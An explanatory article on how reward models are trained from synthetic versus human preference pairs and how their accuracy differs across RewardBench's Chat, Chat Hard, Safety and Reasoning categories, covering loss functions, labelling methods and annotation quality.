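# Synthetic versus human preference data for reward models, by evaluation category

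## Reward models, preference pairs and evaluation categories

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score an AI system's responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers need a trained model because they have no formula for much of what they want from an assistant. They can write a program to check a sum, but not to check whether an explanation is clear or a condolence letter is tactful.

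The reward model learns its scores from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a preference label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use machine labels instead, usually from another language model. Pairs labeled this way are called synthetic preference data. How well they replace human data seems to depend on what the reward model has to judge. In some matched comparisons, reward models trained on synthetic data do as well as those trained on human data on ordinary conversation, but worse on safety and reasoning.

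### What a reward model is for

Developers usually train assistants in three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians. They first train a general language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy toward responses that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

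Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that developers have to learn the reward for an assistant from data, whereas in a board game the rules define it. A mistake in the labels can therefore pass into the reward model and from there into the assistant. Reward models are also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, an assistant writes several responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

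Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing a perfect one from scratch, especially for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. This is a reason to ask annotators for comparisons instead of ideal answers. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert extends the claim to models, which can often tell the better of two answers before they can write it. The case for synthetic labels depends heavily on that extension, because a reward model can learn from a language model that recognises better answers than it can write, but the labels also pass on the language model's mistakes when it fails to recognise the better answer.

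### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues' running example is a preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on responses from many language models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person judging the responses preferred GPT-4's.

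To turn that choice into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. With r for the reward, the probability that someone prefers the chosen response is

P = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

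where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_chosen) gives the second form. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If both answers had the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. The pull on the scores equals one minus the probability, so it is almost three times as strong for the reversed pair (0.73) as for the correctly ranked one (0.27). The direction of the pull depends on the label, so if the annotator had marked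 the Zuma answer as chosen, the same arithmetic would move the model toward Zuma.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as 2 and 1. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. A Bradley–Terry reward can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another reward for the same prompt.

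Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. The model therefore learns whatever tends to distinguish the two. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, so other pairs are needed to determine which of those properties led to the preference. If longer answers win most of the time across the dataset, the model may well learn to reward length.

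In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". People's preferences change with context and wording, and they mix helpfulness, honesty, tone and taste, which the model reduces to one number. This limitation applies to both human and synthetic data.

### Classifiers and judge models

This kind of reward model is called a classifier, although it outputs a score. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a trained language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The classifier scores each response in a pair separately.

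A judge model can still generate text. Its input contains instructions for judging, the user's prompt and, usually, both responses. It often reasons in words before giving a verdict of A, B or, in some versions, a tie. Developers can train a judge or use an ordinary chat model without further training. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct verdict. This resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but it contains no separate reward for each response. Because the judge reads both responses together, their order can change the verdict. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this on two of its tests by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging.

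Classifiers and judges perform differently even on the same data. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, found that judges without special training did 9 to 36% worse than Bradley–Terry classifiers on test pairs similar to the classifiers' training data. Trained judges can do better than classifiers. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained one of each from the same small Llama model on the same labelled pairs, the judge was clearly better at ranking responses, though most of its lead disappeared when the two supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. A comparison between a judge trained on synthetic data and a classifier trained on human data is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the data.

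A chat model used as a judge can serve as the reward model itself in one experiment and supply the labels used to train a classifier in another.

### The three parts of a pair

A preference pair has a prompt, two responses and a label, and each part can come from a person or a machine. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, separates the three parts because when they vary together, nobody can tell which of them makes a dataset good.

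In the South African pair, a person wrote the prompt, two language models wrote the responses and a person chose between them. Much of what researchers call human preference data is a similar mixture of human and machine work. HelpSteer2, which serves as the human data in several comparisons, takes more than 95% of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Language models wrote about 94% of its responses. At least three people rated each response, and those ratings are the main reason to call the data human.

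A judge-labelled pair has the same prompt and answers as a human-labelled pair, but a judge model chooses the better answer. Only the labels differ, so if a reward model trained on many judge-labelled pairs performs worse than one trained on the human labels, the labels are the cause.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues instead had a language model answer the user's prompt, then invent a closely related prompt and answer that one well. The second answer became the rejected response to the original prompt. For the South African question, the related prompt might ask who was president in 2015, and a good answer to that is "Jacob Zuma". The pair could look just like the original, but no human or machine has compared the two answers. This is a constructed pair, meaning that its label follows from how the developers built it.

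A program could also check both answers against the name of the current president and mark the one that matches as chosen, which makes an answer-checked pair. Lambert's examples are a correct solution to a maths problem paired with an incorrect one, and a response that obeys an instruction to use only lower-case letters paired with one that ignores it.

Some datasets are almost entirely human or almost entirely synthetic. In Stanford Human Preferences, Reddit users wrote the posts that serve as prompts and the comments that serve as responses, and their votes determine the labels. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment but scored higher. *TaP* (2025) presents an almost entirely synthetic dataset, in which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 wrote prompts on 724 university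 subjects and GPT-4 supplied the labels.

A comparison of synthetic and human preference data can either change the labeller on identical pairs or compare two datasets that share neither prompts nor responses. The second kind is easier to run because the datasets already exist, but it is much harder to interpret because the best dataset can vary by task. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that one dataset led on chat, another on reasoning and a third on safety, largely regardless of the number of training pairs.

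### Accuracy and the four categories

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of responses where they already know which response is better. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. A classifier ranks a pair correctly when it gives the better response a higher reward, and a judge does so when it picks the better response. The size of the gap between rewards doesn't affect accuracy, so rewards of 2 and 1 count the same as rewards of 1.01 and 1. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

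The benchmark behind most of the comparisons is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced. Its main set of 2,985 test pairs falls into four evaluation categories:

- Chat sets a thorough, correct answer to an open-ended request against a weaker one.
- Chat Hard uses trick questions and responses that differ subtly, some of them well written but answering a slightly different request.
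- Safety rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests, and also answering harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning sets correct maths solutions and working code against versions with errors.

An overall score can hide large differences between these categories. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained two judges from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one on their constructed pairs and the other on HelpSteer2. They also quote the result of a classifier that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

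| Reward model and training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, constructed pairs | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Judge, HelpSteer2 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Classifier, HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The judge trained on synthetic data leads the HelpSteer2 judge by 0.6 points on Chat, but the category has only 358 pairs, so the lead amounts to about two pairs, too few to matter. It trails by 4.6 points on Safety and 5.1 on Reasoning. Comparisons between reward models need care, because the classifier was trained on the same human dataset as the HelpSteer2 judge, yet scores ten points higher on Chat Hard and more than five points lower on Chat. Those gaps are also hard to interpret, since the classifier started from a different version of Llama 3 and learned to predict numerical ratings instead of choosing between responses.

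The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for a pair about poetry as for a pair about code, so it doesn't explain why the source of the labels would matter more in some categories than in others. Machines may label some kinds of pair worse than others. In the South African pair, the correct answer also looks like the better one, so a labeller who knew nothing about South Africa might still choose it. Many Chat pairs are probably as easy to label. Much of the Reasoning category is harder. Lambert and colleagues note that in many of its code pairs, the two responses differ by only one or two tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads. In Safety, the label depends on a view of what an assistant ought to refuse. But the two judges in the table were trained on different prompts and responses as well as different labels, and any of the three could have produced the gap.

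## How machine and human preference labels are produced

A preference label may come from a single call to a language model, or from three people's ratings, checked by at least two reviewers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe machine labelling as a substitution, in which developers want the probability that a person would prefer one response to another but use the probability that a model assigns. The quality of the substitute depends on how the model produces it. Human labels also vary with the annotators' expertise, their instructions and the tools they are allowed to use.

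### Ratings from a judge model

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a large dataset labelled by a GPT-4 judge. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write responses. The pool ranges from GPT-4 to small open models. It includes strong and weak members of the same families so that a family's writing style doesn't indicate the quality of its answers.

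GPT-4 then rated each of the roughly 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instructions defined each score and required GPT-4 to give a reason for every rating. GPT-4 rated all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent between calls. Averaging the four ratings gives each response one score, and comparing these scores yields up to six preference pairs per prompt.

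Cui and colleagues could partly test these choices because GPT-4 had also given each response an overall score in a separate call, without seeing the other three. A reward model trained on the overall scores did about as well as one trained on the aspect scores on three sets of human-labelled pairs, and about three points worse on a fourth. Either the separate aspects or the side-by-side view could explain the difference, since the overall scores lacked both.

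Cui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 judges responses as people do by asking three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. The students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did. But GPT-4 and the students diverged on coding, maths and logic, where the students' verdicts were close to those an expert reached by working out the correct answers.

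Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who present a rival human-labelled dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, object that GPT-4's own accuracy limits the quality of such labels. They also note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. The second objection seems stronger, because a reward model can average out some scattered mistakes, but a preference for one style of writing recurs across many pairs. GPT-4 is also among the 17 models whose responses it rated.

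### Labels from written principles

UltraFeedback's instructions describe quality in general. To label harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 narrower principles for choosing the less harmful of two responses. Under one principle, the model picks what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started from 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. For each prompt, the assistant in training produced two responses. A second model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). They read off the probabilities this model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next text and scaled them to add up to one.

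The result is a soft label, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, where a hard label would say only that A is better. The reward model's loss then has a term for each side. With q for the label's probability that A is better and d for the reward of A minus the reward of B, it is

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = q, so a label of 0.8 pulls the two rewards toward a gap of 1.39. With a hard label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and suggested that this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

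The feedback model's probabilities were no longer accurate when they asked it to reason step by step first. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was a close one. They therefore clamped these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 became 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41. Clamping preserves which option the model preferred but discards nearly all the information about how strongly it preferred it, yet it gave better results than leaving the labels alone or limiting them to between 0.2 and 0.8.

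Principles are easier to change than human labels, which may have to be collected again if the standard changes. When the trained assistant became too accusatory, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage such responses. They trained the reward model on a mix of the machine's harmlessness labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people had labelled more than two-fifths of the training pairs.

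Lambert notes that AI feedback began with pairwise preferences like these and has since grown to include rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer.

### Relabelling the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came closest to directly replacing human labellers with a machine. RLAIF and RLHF stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. They took existing human-labelled pairs of responses for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label them again. For each task, they then trained reward models on the same prompts and responses, with either the human or the machine labels.

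The judge's input began with instructions and, in some versions, a few solved examples. The text and the two candidate responses followed, and the input ended with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues computed the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and again used them as a soft label. They ran every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

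If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.7. A judge that always gave 0.8 to whichever response came first would give A 0.8 and then 0.2, which average to 0.5, a label that expresses no preference. Averaging over both orders therefore keeps pure position bias out of the reward model's training data, but the resulting label gives no information about which response is better. Lee and colleagues found more position bias in smaller judges, so smaller judges probably produce more of these uninformative labels.

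Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions and measured the percentage of cases in which the judge's preferred response matched the human choice. In the versions with reasoning, the judge first wrote an explanation, which they added to the input before asking for the verdict.

| Input to the judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
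| Basic question, two solved examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Basic question, reasoning first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

No prompt wording is best for all three tasks. Solved examples help with harmlessness but slightly hurt on the other two tasks, while detailed instructions help mainly with summaries. Lee and colleagues used the best-performing prompt for each task to produce their training labels. They could identify it only because they had human labels to compare with, so a developer without human labels would have to guess which prompt works best.

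The choice of judge mattered more than the wording. On summaries, agreement with human labels was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs. This comparison probably favors the judge, because they kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident.

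### Pairs with a built-in label

A judge can be wrong about which of two responses is better. Constructed pairs don't need a judge, because one response is made worse on purpose. In the method of Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly altered version of the prompt. The language model Mixtral wrote the altered prompts and both responses.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues were training a judge, which, unlike a classifier, needs examples of written reasoning as well as labelled pairs. For each pair, they put the two responses in random order and sampled 15 judgements, each with its reasoning and verdict. They discarded judgements whose verdict contradicted the built-in label and kept one of the rest at random. If none of the 15 matched the label, they dropped the pair. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the remaining judgements, used the improved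 judge to produce new ones, and started the next round of training from the original model. They expected the training set to grow from round to round, because a better judge matches the built-in label on more of the difficult pairs.

This filter checks the reasoning against the label, but it protects only weakly against wrong labels. Suppose a judge reaches the built-in verdict one time in ten because the supposedly worse response is better. If the 15 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. Most such pairs would stay in the data, each with reasoning supporting the wrong verdict. The built-in label also records only which response addresses the user's question, and nobody has checked whether that response is correct. This matters because Mixtral had classified the main experiment's 20,582 prompts as reasoning.

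*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edits the response instead of the prompt. A language model writes a first response, and the developers decide whether the second should be better or worse. The model receives the first response, that decision and a list of qualities such as accuracy and coverage. It selects some of the qualities and writes a second response that is better or worse than the first in those respects.

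In one example, a Reddit user's parents have a breakdown and call a roadside assistance service, but a police officer insists on an immediate tow by another company, which charges $115. The first summary includes all of this. The model's deliberately worse version leaves out the call for assistance and the order to move the car at once. It is still fluent and reports the cost correctly, so a reward model has to detect the omissions, which is much harder than rejecting an incoherent response.

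Shen, Xu and colleagues justify the method by examining how far training on synthetic pairs departs from training on human ones. They define a weight β for each labelled pair, equal to its probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in human-labelled data. If β is 1 everywhere, the two kinds of training have the same objective. If people would prefer response A to response B 95% of the time and a judge flips the human verdict in 10% of cases, the judge prefers B with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, compared with 0.05 for people. The label favouring B therefore has a β of 2.8, so training gives it almost three times the weight it would have in human data. This distortion grows as the human preference becomes clearer.

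Shen, Xu and colleagues argue that the main distortion in RMBoost comes from the responses, since a deliberately edited response differs from one the model would write normally. But their formula for constructed pairs also includes the chance that people would agree with the label, and they cancel this term, which amounts to assuming that the second response turned out better or worse as instructed. The method relies mainly on models following such instructions more reliably than they compare two finished responses. This may be true, but it is an assumption about the model. In an optional check, a judge compares the finished responses and poor pairs are removed. Skipping this check lowered reward model accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points on three test sets, which suggests that most of the labels were already usable.

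### Sorting solutions by a known result

Some prompts have an answer that a program can check. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also made preference pairs from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with known answers. A model attempts each problem several times. Solutions that reach the known answer become chosen responses, and the others become rejected responses.

If the correct answer is 18 and four attempts give 18, 18, 20 and 18, the third can be paired as the rejected response with any of the others. If all four attempts give 18, or none does, there is no pair. The method therefore selects problems that the model solves only some of the time, which are probably among the more useful for training.

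An answer-checked label doesn't depend on whether the labeller can follow the solution, so a long, confident solution with a wrong answer is as easy to reject as a short one. But the check covers only the final result, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, and a clear explanation has no advantage over a confusing one. This method also relies on people to write the problems and establish their answers.

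### Human ratings with heavy filtering

To collect human labels for HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia worked with about 1,000 US annotators hired through Scale AI. The annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would show up in the scores.

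If the first three people to rate a response were more than two points apart on helpfulness, two more people rated it, and the final data kept the three ratings that agreed most. Every annotation went through at least two human reviews, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts with programming code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge them.

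They measured inter-annotator agreement with a version of Cohen's κ (kappa), a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two people's ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring makes a difference of four points count 16 times as much as a difference of one.

| Quality rated | At first | After improvements | After final filtering |
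|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Part of the first rise in agreement reflects better labelling, because Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines on questions such as how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. Part of it comes from selection, because keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement even if nobody judges better. The last step only removed the roughly 10% of samples on which the annotators were still more than two points apart on helpfulness. In all, about half of the annotations were left out of the final dataset.

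The 0.791 therefore describes only the pairs that were kept, and people would agree less on an arbitrary pair. Dropping the other pairs may be worthwhile for training a reward model, since the remaining labels contain less noise. But it also removes some of the cases in which reasonable people differ, so these cases are rarer in the training data than in use.

### Specialist annotators

The follow-up dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, added the specialists and speakers of other languages that HelpSteer2 had lacked. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and maths questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual pairs.

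Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. They rated the pair on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, and wrote a short justification. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped a pair if anyone marked neither response as valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three closest judgements, discarded the pair if these still differed widely, and otherwise averaged them.

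After this filtering, κ was 0.890 overall and 0.897 for code. HelpSteer2's 0.791 measured agreement on ratings of single responses, while these figures measure agreement on comparisons, so the rise does not reflect an equal improvement in the annotators. Nvidia's earlier comparisons for the HelpSteer2 prompts had already reached 0.878. The more important gain is in coverage, because people with relevant training had now labelled nearly 9,000 code pairs of the kind HelpSteer2 had tried to exclude.

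Nvidia used annotators from different companies. Those from Scale AI mostly expressed clear preferences, while those who labelled the multilingual pairs, from another company, more often called one response only slightly better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses were closer in quality.

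### Human labels with lighter controls

Three years earlier, Anthropic had relied much more on its annotators' own judgement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Annotators talked with a language model that offered two responses at each turn, and they picked one to continue with. They picked the better response when collecting helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, so the other counts as preferred in training.

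The annotators largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai, Jones and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They identified about 20 prolific workers, who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and assessed them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not filter workers by label quality, and assumed that those who wrote well would also choose well between responses.

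Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic later compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 pairs and found only about 63% agreement. If both responses are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so κ is roughly (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. This κ is not strictly comparable with the HelpSteer figures, which come from filtered data and give partial credit for near agreement. The researchers called the agreement poor compared with similar projects, although they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

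Bai, Jones and colleagues told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that a link makes an answer better, even if the link is broken.

### What annotators gain from tools

Comparing the HelpSteer datasets with HH-RLHF can't show which controls matter because the datasets differ in too many ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test. Annotators checked existing preference pairs under three sets of conditions, and the researchers then trained reward models on the results and averaged their scores across several benchmarks. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

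The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw a description of the task, which covered its category, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want from a good response, and how to judge that particular pair. It rose by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which also gave annotators search engines and AI assistants.

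The same annotators worked under all three conditions but on different sets of pairs, to keep them from remembering earlier answers. Before the test, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare human judgement could therefore be due to a difference between the sets, and the increase from 0.4 to 1.1 is only slightly larger than 0.6 points. The gain from the full protocol is well above 0.6 points.

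This is good evidence that annotators choose better when they can look things up and test them. The protocol required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run code and verify the result. Since annotators received the search engines and AI assistants together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A language model had also already written the task descriptions behind the 1.1-point gain.

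Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call the result human annotation, on the grounds that annotators could not rely fully on a model and made the final decision themselves. The rules of HelpSteer3-Preference would forbid the same use of AI assistants. "Human label" can therefore mean one crowdworker's unaided choice, the average of three specialists who agree, or a person's decision after consulting a language model. A judge model that matches the crowdworker may still fall well short of the specialists. If it matches the assisted annotator, their labels may agree partly because a similar model helped produce both.

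The judge trained on HelpSteer2 labels is also a mixed case. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues combined the five human ratings into one score and treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. An extra point of correctness adds 0.8 to the score, and an extra point of verbosity subtracts 0.4. A language model then wrote the reasoning the judge learned from, and the human ratings served only to select reasoning whose verdict matched the preferred response.

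## What each evaluation category asks a reward model to prefer

Someone chose the better response in each of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, just as a person or a machine labels the pairs in a training set. If both sets of labels reflect the same habits, a reward model can score well partly by learning those habits.

Lambert and colleagues had no human preference data for most of the benchmark. They mainly took prompts and responses from existing datasets, paired the responses using simple rules, and relied on manual checks, some done by the datasets' creators. The table groups the 23 subsets by what their labels are based on.

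| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 290 | From a stronger model | From a weaker model | The models' overall win rates |
| Chat | 68 | GPT-4 score of 9 or 10 | GPT-4 score of 1 to 5 | GPT-4's scores |
| Chat Hard | 37 | GPT-4 score of 7 or 8 | GPT-4 score of 5 or 6 | GPT-4's scores |
| Chat Hard | 100 | Better ordinary answer | Worse ordinary answer | People's judgement |
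| Chat Hard | 319 | Does what the user asked | Misses the request | How the pair was built |
| Safety | 490 | Refusal or harmless answer | Harmful answer | A rule about what to refuse |
| Safety | 250 | Helpful answer | Refusal | A rule about what to answer |
| Reasoning | 447 | Reference solution | A model's wrong solution | Known answer |
| Reasoning | 984 | Working code | Code with a bug | Known bug |

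In RewardBench, 105 labels (3.5%) come from GPT-4's scores. Constructed and answer-checked pairs make up well over half of the benchmark. Only about 100 labels come from people comparing two ordinary answers, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did. RewardBench therefore mostly doesn't measure agreement with human taste, so a reward model trained on human labels has no automatic advantage on it.

### Chat: broad quality

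The Chat pairs come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests in which a language model grades chatbots' answers. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. For another subset, Lambert and colleagues picked two models of very different quality whose answers have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so a reward model gains little by favouring longer answers.

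In the Chat category, a reward model should prefer the response that is better overall, which may still be wrong. One MT-Bench prompt asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a passage about the Amazon. The chosen response gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected response gives 1, 2 and 1. The passage actually contains "Amazon" seven times, "river" six times and "you" twice, if "river's" and "you'll" count. Both responses are wrong, and the chosen one is only slightly closer, but GPT-4 had given it a 9 and the other a score between 2 and 5. Lambert and colleagues checked the MT-Bench responses and discarded about 10% of them, but they kept this pair.

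Most Chat pairs are easy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 different chat models on the same HelpSteer2 ratings. Most scored between 90 and 97% on Chat, a range too narrow to separate good reward models from mediocre ones. The weakest, built from a small Falcon3 model, still ranked 84.6% of the Chat pairs correctly, even though its scores on Chat Hard (31.6%), Safety (53.2%) and Reasoning (46.2%) were close to or worse than guessing. When synthetic and human data tie on Chat, the most likely reason is that almost any preference data is good enough for this test.

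### Chat Hard: matching the instruction

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool judge models. In an invented example, a user asks for three countries that border Switzerland. The chosen response is "France, Germany and Italy". The rejected response answers a different question, naming the Rhine, the Rhône and the Inn and describing each river's source in the Swiss Alps in an elegant, accurate sentence.

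LLMBar produces its rejected responses in four ways. In 134 pairs, the rejected response answers a closely related instruction from existing data, and in 92 it answers a similar instruction written by GPT-4. In another 47, GPT-4 deliberately gave an unhelpful answer to the original prompt. People wrote or selected the remaining 46 pairs individually. A reward model has to compare each response with the exact wording of the prompt, because fluency and factual accuracy often don't separate the two responses.

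### Safety: a policy boundary

One Safety prompt is a question about how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen response gives advice on setting the scene, building suspense and showing the aftermath. The rejected response is a refusal to help with descriptions of violence. The pair comes from XSTest, a dataset with many harmless requests of this kind. Lambert and colleagues followed the intentions of XSTest's creators, though some people might want an assistant to be more cautious here.

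In the other 490 pairs, the assistant should refuse or give a harmless answer. For 200 of these, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, which Lambert and colleagues found more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. The harmful responses came from Dolphin, an uncensored version of the open model Mistral 7B.

A reward model that always preferred the refusal would rank these 490 pairs correctly and the other 250 wrongly, for a Safety score of 66%. Two training sets could therefore produce the same Safety score while teaching very different policies. UltraRM-13b, a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback, preferred the helpful answer in 94.8% of the pairs where the assistant should respond, but preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault. It preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests, but the helpful answer for only 41.6% of the harmless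 ones.

The starting model also affects the Safety score. Ahrabian and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and one from the version Meta had already trained as an assistant. The first scored 64.7% on Safety and the second 84.6%, while their Chat scores differed by less than two points. Much of what a reward model prefers in the Safety category can come from training before it saw any preference pairs.

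### Reasoning: correctness

Two-thirds of the Reasoning pairs are programs from HumanEvalPack, which contains the same 164 problems in six programming languages, each with a working and a faulty solution. For example, if a function should count the items in a list that are above a limit, the chosen version might compare each item with the limit using ">" and the rejected version using ">=". The two programs look almost identical and give different results only when an item equals the limit. A reward model can't choose between them by style and has to choose based on what the code does.

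Each maths pair contains a reference solution from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4 trained for maths. The two solutions come from different sources and usually look different.

Lambert and colleagues give maths and code equal weight in the Reasoning score, although code supplies 984 pairs and maths only 447. Each maths pair therefore counts 2.2 times as much as a code pair. A five-point gap in Reasoning could come from a ten-point gap in maths and no difference in code, so the category score alone can't show which skill a reward model failed to learn from a dataset.

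### Clues that may favour one kind of data

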